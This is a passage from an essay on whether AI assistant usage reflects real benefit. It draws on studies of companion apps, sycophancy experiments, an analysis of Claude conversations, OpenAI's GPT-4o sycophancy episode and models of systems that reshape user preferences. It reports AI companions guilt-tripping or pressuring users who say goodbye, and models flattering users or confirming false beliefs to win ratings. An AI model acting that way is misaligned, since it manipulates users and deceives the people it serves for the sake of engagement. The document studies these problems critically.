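| Incentive | Does the system score better if the person's behaviour changes? | Yes, if the company trains for longer sessions |
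| Intent | Does the system act as if it had planned the effect? | Hard to tell from the reply alone |
| Covertness | Does the person fail to notice the influence? | Often, because it looks like ordinary chat |
| Harm | Is the person worse off? | Slightly, if they lose sleep and learn nothing |

Intent is the hardest part to establish, because training can give a model a habit that nobody planned. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests inferring intent from the designers' aims, the product's purpose or foreseeable effects. A company's own tests therefore matter, because once an A/B test has shown that a clingy goodbye lengthens sessions, the company can no longer call that effect an accident.

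An assistant can be both valuable and manipulative. A lonely person may get real comfort from an hour's conversation, then stay another twenty minutes because the assistant made them feel guilty about leaving. Evidence of manipulation is a reason to discount those twenty minutes but not the hour, and the value of the hour doesn't excuse the manipulation.

Even without manipulation, people keep using assistants for reasons other than their value. They may do so out of habit, because an assistant is the default in an app they already have, or because they have nobody else to talk to. Some stay because leaving is a nuisance. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) describes platforms that let people delete an account only from a desktop browser, or that require confirmation by email. These reasons need not involve deceit, but they all raise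 the usage figures that companies treat as a sign of value.

### Saying goodbye to a companion app

Users of companion apps often say goodbye before they leave, so De Freitas and colleagues studied that moment. In three sets of real conversations, 11.5% to 23.2% contained a farewell, and among the longest conversations more than half did. A farewell is unusually clear evidence that a user wants to leave, and it comes just when a company has most to gain from changing the user's mind.

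The researchers audited six popular apps. 200 times per app, they had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye. Two people classified the replies. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used at least one pressure tactic, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, used none of these tactics, so companion apps can evidently operate without them.

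These figures describe how the apps treat a simulated new user, not how often real users encounter the tactics. On some of the apps, the researchers also picked popular characters at random, and a user who chooses a possessive vampire may want a character who won't let them go. The audit also can't establish whether companies trained for the behaviour, wrote it into instructions or never noticed it, and De Freitas and colleagues leave the question open.

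To test whether the tactics work, the researchers ran an experiment with 1,161 adults. Each person chatted for fifteen minutes with a companion called Jessie, then said goodbye as instructed. Jessie replied with either a neutral goodbye or one of five lines modelled on tactics found in the audit. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Average extra time (seconds) | Average extra messages |
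|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.23 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in role-play | 63 | 1.59 |
| Complaint about not getting an answer | 55 | 1.46 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 | 0.98 |
| Plea that Jessie exists only for the user | 42 | 0.93 |

Every tactic prolonged the conversation, though the most effective one added less than a minute and a half. If the extra messages came from enjoyment, a company could fairly call them a benefit, so the researchers asked participants how they had felt when they read Jessie's reply. Curiosity explained the effect of the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages after all five tactics. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the extra messages.

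A second experiment with 1,160 people tested the hint again. The hint raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while enjoyment stayed at about 57 with or without it. It worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so its effect didn't depend on a bond with Jessie.

Curiosity is a respectable reason to continue, and nobody accuses a novelist of manipulation for ending a chapter on a cliffhanger. But the novelist has written the next chapter, whereas Jessie used the same line with everyone in the group, whatever they had talked about, and so was promising something that didn't exist yet. The enjoyment result should also be read with some care, because participants were asked whether it would be fun to go on, but not afterwards whether they were glad they had.

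The researchers read 250 conversations in which someone had replied to a pressure tactic, fifty for each tactic. In about 75% of them, the person said again that they wanted to leave. About 43% of people answered politely, and one offered to come back after eight in the evening. A dashboard would count all of these messages as engagement, including the ones from people trying to leave.

One weakness of the experiment is that participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so some may have been happy to stay. The experiment also lasted only one session, and users of a real app might learn to ignore the trick or leave for good.

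Competition could solve the problem if users punished companies for manipulating them. De Freitas and colleagues tested this by showing 1,137 people a single exchange from an invented app. Those who read the arm-grabbing line or the desperate plea were much more inclined to stop using the app and warn others. Those who read the hint were no more inclined to do either than people who read a neutral goodbye, although they rated it as more manipulative. So competition may discourage the crude tactics but not the most effective one.

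### Flattery and the wish to return

Sycophancy is harder to spot than pressure to stay, which comes when the user has already said they want to leave. With sycophancy, the user asked for an opinion and got one. LawZero's *Are you the customer, or the product?* gives the example of someone who has made money for three months and wants to quit their job and day-trade. A flattering assistant tells them they have a rare edge, while a useful one says that three months is too short to tell skill from luck and asks about their savings.

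In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how common sycophantic replies are. Across eleven leading models, AI endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had ruled against the writer in every case, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

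They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the most realistic experiment, 800 participants described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a model that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it.

| Effect of the endorsing model, compared with the disapproving one | Change |
|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −10% |
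| Stated likelihood of returning for similar questions | +13% |

Across the three experiments, participants also rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. A company that chose between the two models by ratings, or by how likely users said they were to return, would pick the one that left people less willing to mend a quarrel.

People who were told that the advice came from an AI trusted it less than advice they believed a human had written, but it swayed them just as much. Participants often described the sycophantic model as objective or fair, which makes it hard to argue that users know they are being flattered and have decided they like it.

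The experiments had no neutral model. Cheng and colleagues found that people tended to read attempts at neutral replies as agreement. Without a neutral comparison, the 13% could mean that flattery attracts people or that criticism drives them away, and only the first would be use produced by bad influence. The experiments also measured stated intentions rather than actual visits. Some participants who discussed conflicts from their own lives were presumably in the right. The other two experiments avoided this last problem by using dilemmas that the forum had already judged, and their effects were larger.

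Whether this is manipulation depends on which of the four parts are required. The incentive exists wherever ratings feed into training, and participants mostly failed to notice the influence, which can arise without anyone planning it. Intent matters little to what we can infer from use, because praise inflates ratings equally whether or not an engineer meant it to.

### Conversations that users rate highly

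Laboratory results don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. In January 2026, Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere published *Who's in Charge?*, an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week of December 2025. They call a conversation disempowering if it leads the user to false beliefs, to value judgements that aren't really their own, or to actions that don't fit their values. A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Another Claude model classified the conversations, and over 95% of its ratings were within one severity level of a human's.

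Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort a user's picture of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At a hundred million conversations a day, that rate would produce 76,000 such cases daily. Typically the user brought a suspicion or a grand idea about themselves, Claude emphatically confirmed it, and the user built on the confirmation.

The rates differed greatly by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of all use. This analysis therefore gives little reason to worry about people like the programmer, but more reason to worry about someone who asks an assistant every evening whether their sister is treating them fairly.

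The team then looked at a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Among conversations with actual harm, ratings were also above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average when users had acted against their own values, for instance by sending an ex-partner a message that Claude had drafted.

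Users' approval therefore reflects some harms, namely those they come to regret while still in the conversation. It does not reflect false beliefs, because people who hold them think they are true, and most users in that group kept believing them.

One could object that people who ask "what should I say to her?" want to be told, and that it's patronising to call this disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues accept that the ratings could reflect a robust human desire to defer, and that deferring is often harmless. They also compared ratings from different conversations, so nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

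Training on preferences does not necessarily make an assistant more disempowering. Sharma and colleagues took a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies to prompts designed to invite disempowerment. The chosen replies were about as disempowering as replies picked at random. Including other aims in the score seems to have cancelled the bias in users' raw ratings, but it did not lead the model to favour less disempowering replies.

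### GPT-4o, withdrawn and mourned

GPT-4o showed the bias in a product with hundreds of millions of users. According to OpenAI, the thumbs-up reward and other changes in the sycophantic update of April 2025 together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, but OpenAI did not require the model to pass a test for sycophancy before release. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement, blamed the failure on too much focus on short-term feedback.

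The episode gives defenders of user choice some support, because user feedback helped show OpenAI that something was wrong. The release finished on a Friday, and the company knew of the problem by Sunday. But its conclusion fits badly with premise 4. It wrote that it was "our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly", and promised to block future releases based on testers' judgement, even when A/B tests look good.

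OpenAI had gone back to an earlier, more balanced version of GPT-4o, and this was the version people later fought to keep. The company removed it in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after an outcry, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). When OpenAI explained why it would retire the model from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, it wrote that users' comments about GPT-4o's warmth had shaped the newer models.

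On one reading, the protests are revealed preference at its best, since these users had compared the models themselves and some had paid for access to the old one. The figure of 0.1% of users also understates their share of those who had the choice, because it includes free users, who couldn't select GPT-4o. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, found the campaign still active eight months after the model's retirement. One supporter was asking OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it run, so that others could keep it going. He gave a specific and sensible reason for liking it, which was its grasp of jokes and tone in live video.

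On the other reading, GPT-4o had helped create the attachment that people later cited in its defence. It had a reputation for pleasing people, and after months of being agreed with, users were bound to find a franker successor cold. The protesters' comparison of the two models was fair only if using GPT-4o had not changed their standards.

Newer events make both readings less secure. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, reports that fans of GPT-5.6 are now mourning it too and calling its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior. Perhaps some people will protest whenever a familiar model is retired, in which case the protests are weak evidence about either flattery or quality. It would help to have GPT-4o's supporters compare it with a successor in a blind test on their own questions, then show them how often each model had agreed with them when they were wrong. If they still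 chose GPT-4o, the charge of manipulation would be hard to defend.

### When the assistant changes what people want

The second reading raises a problem that better measurement can't solve. Suppose the assistant itself has caused the lonely person to prefer it to friends. If a company asks this person whether they are satisfied, they will sincerely say yes.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put this problem in mathematical form. Developers usually assume that a person's reward function R stays fixed, and train the system to make the total score as high as possible. Carroll and colleagues replace R with a family of functions R_θ, where θ is the person's state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ. In symbols, the model includes a rule

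T(s_(t+1), θ_(t+1) | s_t, θ_t, a_t),

which gives the probability of each next situation s and next state of mind θ, given the present ones and the system's action a. The total score now depends on which θ does the scoring, and the mathematics doesn't supply an answer.

Their example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him one anyway, he becomes a believer and wants more. The first showing scores −100, because Bob still dislikes it, and each later one scores +100. If showing nothing scores 0, then n showings score

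−100 + 100(n − 1) = 100(n − 2),

judged by how Bob feels each time. The total is positive from the third showing on, so any system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him. With ten showings, everything depends on whose judgement counts:

| Whose judgement counts | Score for ten showings | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | 800 | Converts him |
| Bob's at the start | −1,000 | Leaves him alone |
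| Bob's at the end | 1,000 | Converts him |
| Both Bobs must prefer it to nothing | −1,000 and 1,000 | Leaves him alone |

Carroll and colleagues argue that companies already make this choice without saying so. Recommender systems trained on clicks come closest to using Bob's judgement at each moment. Chatbots trained on people's ratings of finished answers come closest to using his judgement at the end. This rewards a model for winning over the rater by any means that works, including flattery.

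Using Bob's judgement at the start as the standard creates other problems. If the system first learns what he wants after his conversion, it will keep him a believer and pull him back whenever he begins to doubt. A therapy chatbot would likewise reinforce the unhealthy ways of thinking a user arrives with, because the user endorses them at that point. Shorter planning doesn't reliably help either. A system that planned only two steps ahead would gain nothing by converting Bob, but short-sighted systems favour clickbait, which brings immediate reward and erodes trust later. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits bad influence or is too cautious to be much use.

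No formula can settle this, because the same scores can also describe influence that most people would be glad of. In another version of the story, Bob hates exercise, and an assistant talks him into a first run, which scores −100. He comes to love running, and every later run scores +100. Carroll and colleagues propose, as a safe option, a rule that Bob must agree both as he was before the change and as he is after it. That rule would forbid the running as well as the conspiracy theories.

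So neither the earlier preference nor the later one should automatically take priority. The two stories differ in how the change came about. The runner learned from experience what running is like, and could have agreed to the plan in advance knowing where it might lead. The believer changed his mind because of false claims. By the same test, the lonely person's new preference deserves as much weight as the old one if it came from experience, but not if it came from the assistant repeatedly agreeing that their friends were selfish.

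It seems that a preference the assistant helped to produce can never serve as evidence that producing it was a good idea. After his conversion, Bob would approve of it whether or not it had been good for him, so his approval isn't evidence either way.

### Who should have to prove it

Premise 3 puts the burden of proof on whoever alleges manipulation. That is a reasonable starting point for recipes and code, because an assistant gains little by misleading someone who will soon see the results.

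Expecting critics to prove manipulation is less reasonable when users can't check for it and the company profits from the influence. A critic outside the company sees only the finished replies, while the company knows which signals it trained on and what its A/B tests showed. It can also easily withhold a suspect feature from some users to test its effect. If the burden of proof stayed with critics, companies would benefit from not investigating.

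Three kinds of evidence should be enough to shift the presumption that use reflects benefit. The first is an incentive, such as a reward for ratings or session length in conversations where flattery or pressure can raise them. The second is a trial in which a feature increases use without changing enjoyment, usefulness or later approval. For example, hinting at one more thing increased messages without increasing enjoyment. The third is what users themselves say. Of the people who kept typing after being pressured to stay when they said goodbye, about three in four said they were trying to leave, whereas Zuckerberg guessed that users are right nine times out of ten. For those messages, the presumption should be reversed.

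The burden of proof should shift most easily in companionship, in advice about other people, and whenever a user tries to leave a conversation, above all when the user is a child or in distress. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300, and both the potential for harm and signs of actual harm increased with vulnerability.

A company that bears the burden of proof could still meet it by explaining the feature to users and showing that most choose to keep it, or that they are still glad of the extra time a month later. The burden should cover only the disputed use. If a company can't justify its companion app's goodbye messages, it would have to stop counting the minutes they produce as evidence in its favor, but could still count the rest of the time users spend on the app.

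## Which standard should guide what assistants are trained to do

If a company can't count the minutes of use that its goodbye messages produce, it needs a better standard than use to train for. Under Premise 4, a developer who trains for users' welfare, the obvious alternative, replaces the users' judgement with their own. That might be a good reason to keep use as the standard if welfare were the only alternative, but a company has at least six standards to choose from.

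### Six possible targets

| Standard | What the company would measure | Programmer | Lonely person | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of use | Hours, messages, return visits | Success | Success | Success |
| Willingness to accept | The payment a user would need to go without for a month | Success, though part of the price may be fear for the job | Success if the evenings would otherwise be empty | Success in term time |
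| Satisfaction at the time | Ratings straight after a reply or a conversation | Success when the code runs | Success | Success |
| Reflective endorsement | Whether users approve of their use when informed, calm and away from the assistant | Probably a success | Depends on the person | Doubtful |
| Well-being over months | Mood, loneliness and satisfaction with life, compared with similar people who use it less | Probably little change | Possibly a failure | Probably little change |
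| Freedom above a floor | Signs of serious harm, and how easily users can change the assistant or leave | Success | Success unless the evenings damage the rest of their life | Success unless the floor covers cheating |

The student's case is the hardest of the three for these standards. The essays would probably be acceptable under five of the six. Well-being over months is one of the five, because questions about mood and loneliness don't measure learning.

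Each standard also goes wrong in its own way when a company trains a model on it. An assistant trained to increase use can lengthen sessions by being harder to leave or slower to finish a job. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) gives a reason to expect this in recommender systems. Clicks and views disproportionately record fast, emotional reactions, so a system trained on them learns more about what people react to than about what they'd choose on reflection. Systems that learn from behaviour can still serve people well. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment in which personalised rankings gave consumers substantially more surplus than a bestseller ranking, although the gains were uneven.

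A model trained to raise users' willingness to accept could learn to make itself hard to replace. This standard looks safer because it puts a price on what the user would lose, but that price is the difference in value between life with the assistant and life without it, so it rises if life without it gets worse. Suppose a month with the assistant is worth 100 to the lonely person and a month without it is worth 80, so they would want 20 to give it up. A year later they have lost touch with their friends, and the figures are 90 and 30. The price has tripled to 60, but even with the assistant the person is worse off than they were a year earlier.

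Training for satisfaction at the time rewards flattery, as the experiments on sycophancy showed, and penalises true answers that people don't want to hear.

Reflective endorsement is harder to collect. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes having a language model help users work out, through dialogue, how they want an AI system to act, then training on the results. But asking people what they want can change what they want. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often form a preference only when asked, and that the wording of a question can reverse it. People also tend to value an option more after choosing it, especially if they had no strong preference before. Someone who has spent their evenings with an assistant for a year may therefore approve of the habit partly because they have already chosen it. If the assistant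 itself leads the reflection, it could learn to help people justify their habits.

Well-being measured over months comes closest to what the critics of heavy use care about, but it makes a poor training signal because the result arrives after thousands of replies and can't show which of them helped.

A minimum standard avoids much of this because it requires less. In *The Code That Binds Us*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues look for a minimal set of requirements that relationships between users and assistants shouldn't violate, and leave each person to decide what kind of relationship they want, if any. They draw the requirements from what people expect of one another: benefit, room for personal growth, autonomy and care. A relationship needn't always be beneficial, but there is a presumption against one whose burdens consistently outweigh its benefits. However, a minimum standard alone gives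 developers nothing to aim for beyond meeting it.

### The case for leaving people alone

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument against overruling people for their own good. He wrote that the most ordinary people have "means of knowledge immeasurably surpassing" anyone else's about their own feelings and circumstances. Outsiders have to rely on general presumptions, which may be false or may not fit the particular person. Mill thought that when the public interferes with purely personal conduct, it probably does so wrongly and in the wrong place.

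A company that measures its users' loneliness is in the position Mill described. It may know that personal conversations with AI make people a little lonelier on average, but not that a particular user has a stammer, has avoided conversation for twenty years, and spends evenings with the assistant practising for a phone call to a brother. Mill also believed that people's powers of judgement, like their muscles, improve only with use. Users may therefore get worse at deciding how to spend their evenings if an assistant quietly steers them towards better choices.

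The economist Robert Sugden raises a different objection in *The Community of Advantage* (2018). He criticises economists who try to recover what people really want by removing the errors from what they choose. This assumes that every person contains a rational agent with coherent preferences, hidden by psychological flaws. Sugden argues that psychology gives us no reason to believe in this inner agent. Someone's desires may simply depend on how food is displayed, so that they take cake when it is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is at the front, without making any mistake of fact or reasoning.

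A lonely person may want to talk at midnight and then, at breakfast, wish they had slept, with no true preference underneath. If so, that would undermine both reflective endorsement and attempts to work out people's purified preferences. Sugden would judge arrangements by the opportunities they give people, and hold people responsible for what they choose, whether or not their choices are consistent.

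Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman's *Escaping Paternalism* (2020) argues that a planner would need to know more than that people put too much weight on the present. The planner would also need to know how strong this bias is in each person, whether other biases offset it, what people already do to control themselves, and whether they would stop if the planner stepped in.

In the earlier example of present bias, another hour with the assistant brings a benefit of 5 now and a harm of h tomorrow. The person gives that harm only 0.6 of the weight they expect it to deserve. Suppose they also worry too much about lost sleep and expect the harm to be 5/3 of its true size. Since 0.6 × 5/3 = 1, the two errors cancel out, and the person stays when h is below 5 and leaves when it is above 5, as they should.

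A company that has measured the present bias but not the worry might add a reminder so vivid that users give tomorrow its full weight. This person would then stay only if 5/3 × h is below 5, so only if h is below 3. Correcting a real bias would make them worse off, because they would give up every hour with a later harm between 3 and 5, and all of those hours were worth having.

Companies also have their own interests. In its August 2025 statement on ChatGPT, OpenAI argued that its goals match those of its users because people who find ChatGPT helpful will want to subscribe for the long term. A subscriber on a flat fee doesn't bring in more money by staying another hour. Advertising weakens that argument, since more time can mean more ads. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI would begin showing ads in ChatGPT but keep its Plus, Pro and business subscriptions ad-free. OpenAI said that ads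 would not influence the answers. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, warns that trusted sources of information could be quietly optimised for profit. It calls for independent audits and a strict separation between the advertising and model alignment teams.

A company could game a well-being score as easily as an engagement score. Suppose 1,000 users rate their lives 6 out of 10 on average, and the 100 unhappiest average 3. If those 100 find the assistant too brisk and leave, the average for the remaining 900 rises to 6.33, although nobody's life has improved. An assistant could also learn to cheer people up just before a survey, or to lower their hopes until their lives seem good enough.

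### Why this doesn't favour engagement

These arguments are strong objections to overriding users' choices on the basis of a score. They give much less support to training for engagement, because engagement is also a target that someone else chose for the user. Meta, for example, decided how much its users' heart reactions should count.

Rizzo and Whitman's list of missing knowledge also applies to a company that treats hours of use as value. The company needs to know which hours people wanted, and it can't tell that from the hours alone. Sugden's principle concerns the options people have. If a company replaces a plain assistant with one that is harder to leave, its users lose an option, even if they spend more time with the new one.

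Mill objected to compelling people for their own good, but he thought it proper to reason with them or try to persuade them. An assistant that mentions at one in the morning that the user has an eight o'clock alarm doesn't compel the user to do anything. Mill was also wary of sellers who profit from excess. He thought the interest that alcohol dealers have in promoting drunkenness was a real evil, and that it could justify restrictions on them that would otherwise violate liberty.

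Defenders of revealed preference can reasonably argue that users' choices are self-correcting, because people can leave an assistant that serves them badly but may never learn that their well-being score is wrong. This argument applies well to coding assistants, which people can compare and replace. It is weaker where leaving is hard or the harm is too gradual to notice, but it is still a good reason to give users' choices a large part in any standard.

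Companies could let users choose what their assistant aims to do. At the start of the school year, a student could pick a mode that gives hints on essays but doesn't write them. A lonely person could ask the assistant to stop suggesting new topics after eleven at night, and a programmer could have it explain its code on Fridays and just write it the rest of the week. A company can learn more from these choices than from another hour of use, because users make them while thinking about what the assistant is for.

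A mode that people can switch off also satisfies Sugden's principle, because it adds an option and removes none. A lock that holds until morning is harder to defend on his view, because it takes options away from the person at midnight, who has as good a claim to be the real user as the person who set the lock. But a user who can choose between a lock, a reminder and no limit still has more options than one who gets only the assistant the company prefers.

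Developers who offer modes still have to use their own judgement, because many people never open the settings and will get whatever default the developer picks. A developer can at least base the default on what a sample of well-informed users say they would want, publish the reason for it, and make it easy to change.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI say they aim for

Both companies publish long documents about how their models should behave, and both combine several of the six standards.

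*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic trains its assistant, Claude, to have. Under it, Claude should respect people's right to make decisions within their own lives, while giving weight to their long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. Claude should not flatter people, or foster "excessive engagement or reliance on itself" where this isn't in their genuine interest. It should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, so that people return to it because it adds something to their lives, not because they feel compelled to.

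Anthropic's guidelines for Claude treat reliance as acceptable if it is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection", so someone who asks for a piece of code needn't be taught how to write it. This changes if the person has said they want to improve their skills, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in their interest. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

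The programmer's request easily passes this test, and the lonely person gets an evening's conversation with an assistant that also takes some interest in the rest of their life. A student who pastes in an essay question without comment gives Claude little information. The word "would" is the test's weak point, because Claude has to guess from a conversation what the person would think on reflection, and premise 4 is an objection to that substitution. Asking the student would be better than guessing, but an assistant that questioned everyone's motives would soon annoy people.

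Askell and colleagues also worry that training an assistant to care about welfare could go wrong. If developers taught Claude always to recommend professional help when emotional subjects came up, even when this wasn't in the user's interest, Claude might generalise from the rule and come to care more about protecting itself than about the user. They admit that it is hard to decide how much latitude to give users, because it means weighing users' well-being against the risk of paternalism.

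OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) is closer to freedom above a floor. It aims to give users as much autonomy as is safe and feasible, and lets them override as many instructions as possible, partly to avoid being paternalistic. But no user or developer can override the rule against engaging anyone in a relationship that undermines their "capacity or desire" for meaningful relationships with other people. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user feels like giving up on friends who never understand them. A good reply suggests telling the friends this, and a bad one agrees that people let you down and invites the user to rely on the assistant. The rule applies even if the user would prefer the bad reply, so this part of the floor is a judgement about welfare.

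Under OpenAI's rules, an assistant instructed to act as a maths tutor in a school's app and give only hints should keep to hints even when the student tells it to ignore those instructions and solve the problem. An ordinary chat has no such instruction to protect the student's learning.

OpenAI's position on time spent in ChatGPT has become more explicit. In August 2025 it wrote that spending less time in the product is often a sign that ChatGPT worked, and it introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions, with a button to keep chatting. The October rules forbid the model to pursue revenue for OpenAI. In one example, a user who is short of money asks about upgrading and learns that the free plan may be enough. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says this commitment also covers "non-beneficial time-on-site".

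That is a sensible commitment, but to keep it OpenAI has to decide what counts as beneficial time. That requires a view of users' welfare, even though OpenAI says in the same post that it doesn't want to train models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own idea of what is good for society. The two positions can be reconciled, because a company can make a limited judgement about welfare when it sets the objective, and publish it for others to criticise, without letting the model make a new judgement about each user in every conversation.

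It is less clear how far practice matches these aims. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution. OpenAI writes that its production models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec, partly because training can inadvertently teach them something else. It has published a set of test scenarios and reports that newer models generally do better on them than older ones. These tests measure whether a model gives the right sort of reply, but not what happens to people who talk to it for a year.

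Evidence from real use, in the GPT-4o episode and the study of users' ratings of Claude, gives OpenAI and Anthropic some reason to distrust the feedback that is easiest to collect.

### Work, advice, companionship and minors

Manzini and colleagues point out that the right norms for a relationship, such as that between a teacher and a pupil or a patient and a therapist, depend on its role and context. The right training target for an assistant also seems to depend on its role and context.

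For work tasks, a company should train its assistant to get the job done, and prefer evidence of success that doesn't depend on how charming the reply is, such as whether the code passes its tests or the user has to redo the work. Return visits are reasonable supporting evidence, since users soon see whether the work was good. Measuring a programmer's happiness would add little. An optional setting that makes the assistant explain more would help programmers who worry about losing skills.

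Advice needs to be judged later, because someone who asks whether to quit a job and trade shares can't immediately tell a good answer from a pleasant one. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* offers a useful measure of regret, defined as what the user lost by following a recommendation rather than what the platform lost by making a poor one. By this measure, an assistant would score better for talking the user out of a bad decision, even if the user gave the conversation a thumbs-down. Bad luck can make good advice look poor, so a company would need to judge many cases together.

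For companionship, reflective endorsement should carry the most weight, provided that someone other than the companion asks users for their view, and does so between chats. Minutes of use and delayed goodbyes should carry no weight. Measured well-being works better as a check than as a target. If a trial shows that a warmer version makes people lonelier, the company should stop training in that direction and tell users what it found. Lonely users would still be free to talk to the companion every evening.

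A welfare-based target is easiest to justify for minors. Mill restricted his principle to adults, and Manzini and colleagues note that valid consent requires the capacity to give it. OpenAI applies additional principles to users under 18 and describes working with outside experts on parental controls and notifications to parents. But parents, like companies, can lack the knowledge they need to decide for someone else. A teenager may stop asking about trouble at home if a parent might be notified. That is a reason to combine strong minimum protections with some privacy, and to give older teenagers more say.

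One general-purpose assistant serves all four uses, often for the same person. Manzini and colleagues imagine a young user who is learning to code with an AI tutor and starts confiding in it. If a company sorted its users into those who want help with work and those who want companionship, it would apply the wrong standard to some of this user's conversations. It therefore has to choose a standard for each conversation. That requires classifying conversations, which leads to errors and reduces privacy.

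People who accept all of this can still disagree about who should set the floor. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that everyone with a stake should negotiate the standards for AI systems, so that the systems can serve people with different values while limiting harm. For the student's essays, the negotiation would include teachers and classmates. None of the six standards measures their interests unless the floor includes harm to others. Defenders of user choice may reply that this would let strangers help decide how the lonely person spends an evening.

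A lonely person might read that daily personal conversations with AI made people lonelier in a large experiment, think it over for a week and still prefer the assistant. Mill and Sugden would respect that decision. Someone who thinks friendship is good for people whether or not they want it could agree that the company should keep serving this person, but still deny that evenings spent talking to the assistant are a success. This disagreement matters for training because a company that rewards the model for such evenings will change how it talks to other lonely people, most of whom haven't read about the experiment or made that choice.

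## How an audit can tell valued use from unwanted use

A company may want to reward its model only for the evenings a lonely person is glad to have spent with the assistant, but usage logs can't show which evenings those are. An outside auditor could learn much more by changing the choices users have and recording what they do. The table lists seven tests and the premise each one bears on.

| Test | Premise | Result that would favour the argument | Result that would count against it |
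|---|---|---|---|
| Compare planned with actual use | 2: choice is good evidence of welfare | People overshoot their plans about as often as they undershoot | They overshoot week after week and say the extra time wasn't worth it |
| Offer voluntary limits | 2, and 4: a welfare-based target overrides the user | Few people want limits, or those who set them barely change their use | Many people set limits, keep them and use the assistant much less |
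| Make real payment offers | 1: heavy use reveals a preference | Heavy users refuse large sums, before and after a spell without the assistant | Heavy users would stop for a few dollars |
| Randomise a pause | 2 | People's lives go worse without the assistant | Their lives go better |
| Track enjoyment and return visits over weeks | 2 | Both hold up | Visits rise while enjoyment and usefulness fall |
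| Ask about impaired control and damage to daily life | 3: addiction and manipulation are exceptions | Very few heavy users report both | Many report both, and people close to them agree |
| Check conversations for pressure to stay | 3 | The assistant lets people leave | It presses them to stay, and use falls but enjoyment doesn't when the company removes the pressure |

Time limits are relevant to premise 4 because users set them for themselves. If someone chooses a limit of 30 minutes and would have stayed for 60 without it, an auditor who reports the difference isn't replacing the user's judgement with someone else's. No experiment can test the moral half of premise 4, that a mistaken choice may still be the user's to make.

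### Running the tests

An auditor could run most of these tests together over about twelve weeks. Every Sunday, participants would say how long they expect to use the assistant in the coming week and what for. After two weeks, the auditor would randomly assign them to four groups. One would carry on as before, one could set limits on their use, one would take a paid two-week break, and one would get a version of the assistant without follow-up offers or goodbyes that press users to stay. Everyone would answer the same few questions each week about enjoyment, usefulness, sleep and loneliness.

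The auditor could run the first three groups without the company's help, by recruiting users directly and blocking the assistant on their devices. The fourth group needs the company's help because only the company can change the product. The company can also supply a random sample of its users, whereas people who answer an advertisement for a study of AI use may be the ones who already worry about their own use.

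Comparing planned use with actual use is the easiest check to make and the easiest to misread. A programmer who planned five hours and spent nine because a bug was hard to fix hasn't lost control. The auditor should therefore ask users at the end of the week whether the extra time was worth it, and check whether their plans are repeatedly wrong in the same direction.

When an audit offers people money to give up an assistant, it would help to price different parts of their use separately. A lonely person might want $100 to give it up for a month but nothing to give it up after midnight, a difference that a single price would hide. Asking people their price again after the break would show whether they had misjudged life without the assistant.

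The auditor should ask users about enjoyment at random moments as well as at the end of a chat, since people tend to remember how an experience ended. The auditor should also count visits that follow a notification separately from visits that users start unprompted, because unprompted visits are better evidence that users wanted to come back.

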